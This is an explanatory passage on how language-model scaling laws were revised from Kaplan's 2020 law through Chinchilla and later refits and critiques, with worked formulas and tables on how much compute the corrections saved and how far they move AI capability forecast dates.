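# Whether revised scaling laws changed AI capability timelines, given what laboratories keep private

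## How a scaling law becomes a forecast date

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how accurately a language model will guess text. Its inputs are the model's size, the amount of training text and the amount of computing used in training. Developers first followed the version in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), from the laboratory DeepMind, corrected that version, showing that developers had been building their models too large and training them on too little text. The correction is known as Chinchilla, after the model that tested it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) then found and repaired a fault in one of the correction's three fits.

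Forecasters combine scaling laws with figures on how fast computing power grows to estimate when AI will reach a capability threshold, a stated level of ability such as automating AI research. Whether revisions to these laws changed the estimates depends on how forecasters convert a formula about predicting text into a year, and on whether anyone outside the leading laboratories can check the formula against the largest models.

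### Parameters, tokens, FLOP and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on.

Loss is the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and the overall loss is the average over all tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 8% would have a loss of about 2.5. Loss is also called cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. As Kaplan and colleagues warned, some of the constants in these laws depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens, so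 two losses are comparable only on the same text split in the same way.

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Running a model forward over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

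A fixed budget therefore fixes the product of N and D, and a developer can enlarge the model only by showing it less text. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, put the choice as one between a model of 100 billion parameters on 5% of the available data and a model of 10 billion on 50%. A scaling law settles it. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted is

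L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The constant at the front is the irreducible loss, which no amount of scale removes because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too few tokens. Here is what the formula gives for some small models (these are calculations, not training runs):

| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Predicted loss |
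|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 80 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.53 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.63 |
| 700 million | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2.63 |

The models in the top three rows use the same amount of compute. Of these, the 1-billion-parameter model has the lowest loss, and its split of the budget is close to compute-optimal, meaning that almost no other split of the same C would give a lower loss. The model in the bottom row reaches the same loss as the 4-billion-parameter model with half the compute. A developer who trusted a wrong law and built the larger model would have used twice as much compute for the same result, and a forecaster has to convert this kind of factor into time.

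### From the fitted law to the year

The conversion runs through five steps:

1. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a law to the losses.
2. They minimise the loss under the constraint 6ND = C, which gives the best N and D for any budget.
3. A forecaster picks a capability threshold and estimates the compute needed to train a model that would reach it.
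4. The forecaster projects how fast the compute behind the largest training runs will grow.
5. The forecast date is the year in which the projection meets the requirement.

Step 3 is difficult because a scaling law predicts a model's loss, but not the loss at which a model could do a researcher's job. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors, avoided this problem by estimating the training requirement from comparisons with the brain and with evolution. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), two later models, Tom Davidson's 2023 model and Epoch AI's GATE, set their training requirement by the same method, then added the effect of AI speeding up its own development.

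Step 4 needs a wider measure than FLOP, because better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less computing. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. In the report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Hernandez and Brown (2020) presented an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They asked how much computing it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. They estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold over those years, which was a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute multiplied by a 25-fold gain from algorithms.

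Algorithmic progress has been faster for language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, a gain of roughly 2.8-fold a year. Any such figure depends on how performance is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute can't be calculated until someone chooses a measure, such as loss on a test set, for judging when old and new methods perform equally well.

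### The date-shift formula

Suppose effective compute stands at E today and grows g-fold a year, and the threshold requires R. The threshold arrives after t years, where E × gᵗ = R, so t = ln(R/E) / ln(g). Now let a revised scaling law multiply the requirement by k. The new waiting time is ln(kR/E) / ln(g), and subtracting the old one leaves

shift in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

Both E and R drop out, so a forecaster who thinks the threshold is near and one who thinks it is remote should move their dates by the same amount if they agree on k and g. If the revision reduces the compute needed to reach the threshold, k is below 1, the logarithm is negative, and the date moves earlier.

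Two growth rates matter for what follows. Cotra and Davidson, forecasting in the early 2020s, assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The rate measured since is 10.7-fold, a figure that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from a review of Davidson's model using Epoch AI's data. (Epoch's figure for physical compute alone also happens to be 3.6, which invites confusion; the 10.7 includes a threefold yearly gain from algorithms.)

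| Requirement multiplied by | Growth 3.6-fold a year (assumed in the early 2020s) | Growth 10.7-fold a year (measured since) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |
| k = 10 | 1.8 years | 1.0 years |

Errors in the requirement that sound large move the date only a little. At the slower growth rate, a revision would have to change the requirement by a factor of more than 300,000 to move the date by ten years. The growth rate, g, affects the date far more. Astral Codex Ten puts the distance that Bio Anchors had to cover at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and under 12 at 10.7-fold. Correcting g therefore moves the date by about a decade, while a tenfold correction to the requirement moves it by less than two years.

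The formula treats g as constant, but most forecasters don't. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, effective compute in the largest training run first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then slows to about 0.4 once developers can no longer give that run a larger share of the world's AI chips. A tenfold revision delays the forecast date by 1.4 years at the first pace and 2.5 at the second. The delay depends on the growth rate around the time the threshold is reached, which may be quite different from today's. In Davidson's full model, AI automates part of the research, which speeds up growth and shortens the delay from the same revision.

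Also, k may not be a single number. *GATE* (2025) points out that an innovation might save a factor of two in training a tiny model and a factor of ten in training an enormous one. Effective compute combines both into one figure. If a correction is worth a factor of 2 at the scale of the experiments and 10 at the scale of the threshold, then at 3.6-fold annual growth the forecast shifts by 1.8 years, rather than the half-year calculated from the experiments.

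Forecasters also risk counting the gain from Chinchilla twice, by lowering the compute requirement because of it and also projecting forward a rate of algorithmic progress that already includes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates for 2017 to 2023, measured in logarithms, to two changes: the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer that language models now use, and the rebalancing of parameters and data that followed Chinchilla. On that account, the historical rate of algorithmic progress already includes at least part of the Chinchilla correction.

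### True date, model output and stated belief

"Chinchilla shortened timelines" can mean at least three different things, and the evidence for each is different.

The true date is when some system crosses the threshold. A model's output is the date calculated from a given set of inputs. A forecaster's stated belief is the date, or probability distribution over dates, that the person endorses after weighing the model's output and what the model leaves out.

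A forecaster's own probabilities can differ from their model's output, even within one report. Davidson's report estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His simulation gives a median of 2.9 years, with a one-in-ten chance each of less than 0.8 and more than 12.5. His own probabilities have nearly the same median, 3 years, but run from 0.3 to 20. He adjusted the simulation's results by eye to allow for sudden jumps in progress and delays in deployment, which it did not include. Changing an input would therefore change the simulation's output immediately, but the effect on Davidson's own probabilities would depend on how much he trusted the simulation.

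A revised scaling law changes the true date only if it leads developers to train their models differently. If they had been wasting compute and the published correction stopped the waste, they will probably reach the threshold sooner. If a leading laboratory had already found the better split of compute and kept it private, publication changes little at that laboratory, though every outside forecaster who used the old law now has to recalculate. The paper could then shift forecasts by a year while barely changing the true date.

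Nobody can directly observe whether the correction changed the actual date on which AI reaches a capability threshold. The date is unknown until the threshold is reached, and even then there will be no history without the correction to compare it with. Claims about the effect have to rest on indirect evidence, chiefly how much compute the correction saved and who was in a position to use the saving.

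### What a test at the frontier requires

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and then checked it with one model of 70 billion. Applying the law to today's leading systems means extrapolating it, and testing that extrapolation requires data from real runs at that scale. Each run's loss is needed, along with its parameter count (N), training tokens (D) and compute (C), or any two of those three if C ≈ 6ND holds. An outsider who knows only the loss cannot tell whether a better result came from a larger model, more text, cleaner text or a new algorithm, and only some of those are relevant to the law.

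Few of these numbers are public for recent frontier models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues could still publish a table of parameters and training tokens for GPT-3 and several of its rivals. Losses were harder to get even then. To check the Chinchilla fit, Besiroglu and colleagues had to recover 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart.

OpenAI and Anthropic have now published some of their losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's figures for 13 models in November 2026, acknowledging that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI measured these losses on text from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain (2026) describe in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing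 Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both companies plot loss against time, but a scaling law requires loss plotted against N, D or C.

Sam McCandlish, the 2020 paper's other lead author, also now at Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many of them far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the remark in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This upper limit helps rule out high estimates, but it is too broad to place any one model on a scaling curve. Outsiders with special access have seen more but cannot share it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, records that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's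 assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

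## What the revisions corrected

The 2020 and 2022 scaling laws imply different ways to split a fixed computing budget between parameters and training text, and the difference is larger for larger budgets.

### The 2020 law

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as the other factors weren't holding the model back. For model size the fit was

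L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The exponent was 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. None of these formulas included an irreducible loss, although the team acknowledged that the curves would have to flatten before reaching zero.

For the best use of a fixed budget they found

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

The exponents add up to 1 because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND). With ten times the compute, a developer following this law would build a model about 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The reasoning was that larger models learn more from each token, so the way to reach a low loss with the least compute is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levels off.

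Developers did roughly that. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, no more than GPT-3, a smaller model.

### Three estimates of the best split

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues re-estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways, using models trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

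Approach 1 compares training curves, which plot a model's loss against the compute used so far. The team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, running each size four times, with the longest run sixteen times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss, then fitted power laws to the parameter and token counts of those runs. Both counts grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

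Approach 2 uses what the team called IsoFLOP profiles. They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each, adjusting the number of tokens so that every run used the whole budget. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate model size, because smaller models lacked capacity and larger ones had seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each curve of loss against model size, took its lowest point as the best size, and fitted a power law through the nine results. The best model size N grew as C^0.49 and the number of tokens D as C^0.51, where C is compute.

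Approach 3 fits one formula to all the final losses at once:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is again the irreducible loss, followed by the parameter penalty and the data penalty. The best split follows by calculus. Substituting D = C/(6N) leaves a loss that depends only on N. A larger N reduces the parameter penalty but increases the data penalty, and the loss is lowest where these two effects cancel:

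αA / N^α = βB / D^β

Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β))

How fast the best model size grows with compute therefore depends only on α and β. If the two are equal, N and D both grow as C^0.5, and tokens per parameter stay the same at every budget. If β is larger, the data penalty shrinks faster, and more of any extra compute should go into parameters. A and B affect the ratio of tokens to parameters, but not whether it rises or falls with scale. The team's fitted values gave N growing as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54.

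All three approaches suggested that model size and training data should grow at nearly the same rate, so a developer who doubles the model should also double the text. Approach 1 estimated the best training set at 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 205 billion for one of 10 billion. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates. The team repeated the IsoFLOP analysis on another collection of web text and on computer code, and got similar results.

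### Chinchilla against Gopher

Training Gopher took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the three approaches, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the optimal model for that budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters, so they trained one at the top of the range.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
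| BIG-bench (62 assorted tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four. Its score was also higher than the 63.4% that competitive forecasters had predicted for June 2023.

Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. With the formula's coefficients as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, Gopher's parameter penalty is 0.05 and its data penalty is 0.13, while Chinchilla's penalties are both about 0.08. The predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so even a small difference in loss can accompany a clear difference in test scores.

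The comparison didn't isolate the effect of the split between model size and training data. Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), which improved its loss and its performance on tasks, and a slightly different tokeniser and mix of text. Because it trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages, so the team put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on tests of text prediction. The most important limitation is that Gopher and Chinchilla were the only two comparable runs at that scale. They are good evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but two models at a single budget can't show how the best split changes as budgets grow, which is what the exponents describe.

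### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. The 2020 team used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for all their models. Partway through such a schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had been set to end at that point, so the 2020 data understated how well short runs could do.

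Two groups tested this explanation in 2024, and both found that it accounts for little of the gap.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the discrepancy between the two laws to how the 2020 team counted parameters. A language model's embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers. The 2020 team left this table out of the parameter count because the results for models of different depths then fell on a single line. The table makes up most of a very small model but only a tiny share of a large one. By Pearce and Song's conversion formula, a model with 1 million parameters outside the table has about 5.7 million in all, and one with 1 billion has about 1.05 billion. Between the two, the 2020 count rises 1,000-fold while the full count rises about 180-fold, so a law fitted to the 2020 count makes the best model size appear to grow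 faster with computing power than it does.

Pearce and Song rewrote the Chinchilla formula to leave out the embedding table and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models covering the range of sizes studied in 2020. Fitting a power law to these curves gave an exponent of 0.74 with the original Chinchilla coefficients and 0.78 with the refitted ones, close to the 0.73 reported in 2020. They also trained five real models, all below 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. With a well-chosen learning rate for each model, the exponent for all parameters stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 when they changed the schedule.

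In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 study with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. They used more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text.

| Setup | Exponent of N, RefinedWeb text | Exponent of N, OpenWebText2 text |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
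| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer converts the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

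The warm-up lasted about 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size. For small models, the optimal training length was close to that or shorter, so they had to train on extra tokens just to get past the warm-up. This inflated the measured optimal number of tokens at small compute budgets, making it seem to grow more slowly with budget than it does.

The last correction concerns the batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each adjustment. The 2020 team mostly used batches of about half a million tokens, which allowed the small models only a few hundred adjustments. They corrected for this mathematically, which lowered their raw exponent of 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues got 0.72 when they tuned these settings but left the other faults in place.

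The two accounts weigh the causes slightly differently because Pearce and Song did not consider the warm-up, but the largest cause is the same in both. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, later found the same effect in a much simpler setting, using transformers with only two layers. With the same learning-rate schedule throughout, they got an exponent of 0.74 when they left out embedding parameters and near-equal growth of model size and data when they counted them.

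The faults that Porian and colleagues corrected all matter less as models grow. The last layer takes a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of a long run, and the results depend less on tuning. The 2020 team fitted their law at the scales where these faults had the most effect, and developers then applied it to models more than a hundred times larger than the largest in the study. If the exponent is too high by 0.23, a model will be 14 times too large after compute grows by five orders of magnitude.

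### The fault in the parametric fit

The three Chinchilla approaches disagreed slightly, but the difference between exponents of 0.50 and 0.46 is larger than it looks. At Gopher's compute budget, Approach 3 gave an optimum of 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. That is about 60 tokens per parameter, whereas the same team had trained Chinchilla with 20, and Approach 3's ratio rose with the budget.

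Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the fitting software had stopped before reaching the best answer. The program searches for the coefficients that give the smallest total error across all the runs. DeepMind's version averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the search ended early. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this.

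Rounding made the published formula less accurate. The paper printed β as 0.28, while its source file gave 0.2849. Because the formula raises the number of tokens to this power, the rounding increases the data penalty by 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

The early stop also explains the paper's strangely narrow confidence interval, which put the exponent of N between 0.454 and 0.455. The team measured uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random samples of their data, but each time the search barely moved from its starting point. Epoch's interval was about 50 times wider. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500.

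The table compares the two sets of coefficients. The last three rows are calculations from them.

| | Published in 2022 (unrounded) | Refitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter penalty | 406.4 / N^0.339 | 482.0 / N^0.348 |
| Data penalty | 410.7 / D^0.285 | 2085.4 / D^0.366 |
| Best split at Gopher's budget | 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |
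| Predicted loss, 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Predicted loss at 10²⁶ FLOP, best split | 1.79 | 1.88 |

The refit brought Approach 3 into line with the other two approaches and with the split between parameters and training data used for Chinchilla itself. Correcting the split made little practical difference. According to the refitted formula, a developer who used the 2022 coefficients at Gopher's compute budget would have wasted about 11% of the compute, because loss changes little near the optimal split.

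The change to E and β matters far more for predicting losses. For the small model in the table, the two formulas agree to two decimal places, but at 10²⁶ FLOP their predicted losses differ by 0.09. Reaching a loss of 1.88 takes 10²⁶ FLOP under the refitted formula and about 2 × 10²⁴ under the 2022 version, about 50 times less. If a forecaster had defined a capability threshold as a loss of 1.88, switching to the refitted formula would have delayed the forecast date by about three years at 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, or 1.7 years at 10.7-fold.

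The refit also has weaknesses. Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses from the colours of dots, which limited their precision to about 0.01. They also left out five runs in which models were trained on extremely little text for their size. Including those runs raises E to 1.89 and β to 0.45, but the exponent of N, which describes how fast the best model size grows, stays at 0.51.

### Miscounted parameters

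*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) identified another problem in the 2022 paper. The 2022 paper lists each model's size and the dimensions of its layers, but calculating the size from those dimensions with the standard formula gives a different number for all 50 models. The average gap is 7.4% and the largest is 15.2%. A modified formula, which counts five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four, matches 44 of the 50 listed sizes, but nobody outside DeepMind can be sure which sizes are right.

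Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with the model sizes as listed, as calculated by the standard formula, and as calculated by the modified one. The best ratio stayed at around 20 tokens per parameter each time, and none of the five coefficients changed significantly.

They then distorted the model sizes to test when the result would fail. Multiplying every size by the same factor changes the best ratio but leaves it constant across budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model distorts the result more, because it makes a large difference to small models and almost none to large ones. As they varied the added amount from negative to positive, α went from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90, and the best ratio began to rise or fall with the budget. Leaving out the embedding table in 2020 was an error of roughly this kind.

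The study used Epoch's code and reconstructed data. It shows that the Chinchilla result holds even with sizeable errors in counting parameters, but it can't show whether the result holds for other architectures or other text, or whether the formula has the right mathematical form.

### What survived and what is still uncertain

The finding that model size and training data should grow at nearly equal rates has held up best, at least on DeepMind's own data. Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the Chinchilla formula with a small neural network, which assumes no power law, and fitted it to the reconstructed losses. On runs held out of the fit, the network's error was little more than half the formula's. The best split of compute between model size and data hardly changed, with N growing as C^0.48 and D as C^0.50, so the finding doesn't depend on the Chinchilla formula, which fits only moderately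 well.

Approach 2, which many laboratories have adopted, also has a flaw. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the valleys are not true parabolas, so the lowest point of the fitted curve lies slightly to one side of the real one unless α equals β. On artificial data with no noise, the method gets the exponents right but the ratio slightly wrong. Experiments centred on the wrong model sizes add to the error. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the formula, which would waste 6.5% of the compute for a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On the Chinchilla data, the waste was 37.9%, or 12.5% after the team filtered out unsuitable runs. Even the largest of these figures would move a forecast by less than five months at 3.6-fold annual growth.

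The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain at frontier budgets. Besiroglu and colleagues found their refit consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 at 10²⁶ FLOP and above. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest budgets than a power law would predict, and warned that their recommended models might still be too large. The best ratio may also depend on how developers set up training. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models with a newer way of scaling the starting weights and learning rates, N grew as C^0.42 and D as C^0.58, though they call this evidence preliminary.

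A more basic objection concerns the plus sign between the two penalties. Adding them implies that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta with two large grids of training runs and found that bigger models gain more from extra text. They proposed

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

which becomes the Chinchilla formula when k is 1. For the runs furthest beyond the fitted range, the average error on Meta's own grid fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other grid it barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.3%. The two formulas also disagree about the best ratio of tokens to parameters, by a factor that reaches 100 at frontier budgets. Videau and colleagues report that theirs follows the measured ratios more closely, but their largest runs used around 10²² FLOP, so the hundredfold gap is itself an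 extrapolation.

E is hard to pin down because researchers have to infer it from how quickly the curve flattens. Over a limited range, a high E with steep exponents produces a similar curve to a low E with shallow ones. Leaving E out is worse because it lowers the fitted exponent. The 2020 exponent relating loss to compute was about 0.05, while the Chinchilla coefficients imply 0.155 to 0.178 for the part of the loss above E. When Pearce and Song fitted simulated Chinchilla data without E, using the 2020 range of model sizes and excluding embeddings, they got 0.066 to 0.069. Barkeshli and colleagues found that dropping E nearly halved the fitted exponent for Pythia, a family of openly available models.

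In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much this ambiguity affects extrapolation. They fitted the Chinchilla formula in the usual way to each of four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Llama 3. Then they searched for other coefficients that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of between 14 and 146, depending on the dataset.

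Some of that spread comes from imperfect searching, since the usual method had not found the best possible fit for any of the four datasets. But better software wouldn't remove all of it. In an artificial example, two fits that Mlodozeniec and Frei proved were within 1% of the best possible still disagreed by a factor of 75.

If a threshold is defined as a loss, factors of 14 to 146 correspond to a spread of about two to four years at 3.6-fold annual growth, or one to two years at 10.7-fold. Forecasts for frontier models must also extrapolate much further than 300-fold. The largest budget in DeepMind's IsoFLOP experiments was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the largest Llama 3 model used more than 12,000 times as much.

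## How much compute the correction saved, and the data it demanded

The argument that Chinchilla shortened timelines is that if developers had been splitting their compute badly, a better split would let them reach the same loss with less compute. They should then reach any threshold that depends on loss sooner. One way to estimate how much sooner is to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, the model it was built to beat.

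### Matching Gopher with half the compute

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, or 5.04 × 10²³ FLOP under the C ≈ 6ND rule. DeepMind's count is 5.76 × 10²³, but comparing the two runs requires the same rule for both. With the coefficients refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, Gopher's two penalties add up to 0.182.

The cheapest run with that loss has to satisfy the condition for the best split, αA / N^α = βB / D^β. The 0.182 then divides into a parameter penalty of 0.0935 and a data penalty of 0.0889, and each gives one of the unknowns:

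N = (482.01 / 0.0935)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 47 billion parameters

D = (2085.43 / 0.0889)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 885 billion tokens

Training this model takes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what Gopher took. It has about 19 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20.

The estimated saving depends on which fit supplies the coefficients. The table repeats the calculation with the rounded values printed in 2022 and with a fit by Czech and colleagues to the 217 reconstructed Chinchilla runs below 10²¹ FLOP. They made that fit mainly to check their software. The last two columns show the saving converted into time with the date-shift formula.

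| Coefficients | Run that matches Gopher | Compute saved | Earlier by, at 3.6-fold annual growth | Earlier by, at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed in 2022 | 16 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 3.9-fold | 13 months | 7 months |
| Refitted in 2024 | 47 billion parameters, 885 billion tokens | 2.0-fold | 6.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Fitted to runs below 10²¹ FLOP | 96 billion parameters, 633 billion tokens | 1.4-fold | 3 months | 1.6 months |

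The 2024 refit is the most reliable of the three, since the printed values contain a known error and the third fit leaves out the largest runs. By that refit, the correction saved the equivalent of about half a year of compute growth at the rate forecasters assumed in the early 2020s, and less at the rate measured since.

Smaller models also take less compute to run. The 47-billion-parameter model would need a sixth as much as Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues counted this among Chinchilla's advantages. The saving leaves a developer more compute for other uses, including research, though it doesn't reduce the amount needed for training.

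### Why the saving grows with the budget

The 2020 law had the wrong exponents as well as the wrong ratio of tokens to parameters, so the fraction of compute that developers wasted by following it grew with scale. If only the ratio had been wrong, both penalties would have shrunk at the same rate as on the best path, and the wasted fraction would have stayed constant.

Under the 2020 split, the parameter count N grows with compute C as C^0.73, and the amount of data D grows as C^0.27. The refitted formula then gives a parameter penalty that falls as C^−0.25 (0.73 × 0.348) and a data penalty that falls only as C^−0.10 (0.27 × 0.366). With the best split, both fall as C^−0.18. At large budgets, the data penalty makes up nearly all the reducible loss for a developer following the 2020 law, so that loss falls as C^−0.10. A run with the best split can match it with compute proportional to C^0.55,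 so the factor by which compute is reduced grows as C^0.45.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, gives a closed-form expression for this saving. It assumes the Chinchilla formula is correct, calculates the loss of a model built to the 2020 recipe, N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, and then finds how much compute a run that split its compute well between parameters and data would need to reach the same loss. Gundlach and colleagues used the coefficients printed in 2022. The last column below shows the same calculation with the refitted coefficients.

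| Budget (FLOP) | Split under the 2020 law | Saving, 2022 coefficients | Saving, refitted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion parameters, 22 billion tokens | 1.8-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 10²² | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 3.4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 10²³ | 222 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 7.3-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion parameters, 139 billion tokens | 18-fold | 7.8-fold |
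| 10²⁶ | 34 trillion parameters, 480 billion tokens | 130-fold | 39-fold |

With the refitted coefficients the two splits coincide at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, which helps explain why small experiments did not expose the mistake.

The correction saves a factor of 39 in compute at 10²⁶ FLOP over following the 2020 law exactly. That saving would bring a threshold forward by nearly three years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or by a year and a half if it grows 10.7-fold. But developers had never followed the law exactly. At Gopher's budget, the 2020 law gives 723 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens, a split that uses 6.3 times the compute an optimal split would need for the same performance. DeepMind chose a split much closer to the optimum, which used twice the compute needed.

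Nardo found the same pattern across 45 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022. The table converts Nardo's fitted trends into yearly growth. Its two hypothetical rows assume the same total compute.

| | Parameters, growth per year | Training tokens, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| If developers had followed the 2020 law | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold |
| What developers did | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold |
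| If developers had followed the Chinchilla law | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold |

Nobody knows how long the mistake would have lasted without the 2022 paper. Nardo gives a reason to think it could have lasted a while, because a developer who believes that extra text hardly helps won't pay for the run that would prove otherwise. But DeepMind paid for such runs within two years, and other laboratories had the same incentive. The sooner someone else would have found the error, the closer the effect on the true date is to the few months calculated from Gopher.

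### How many months of algorithmic progress

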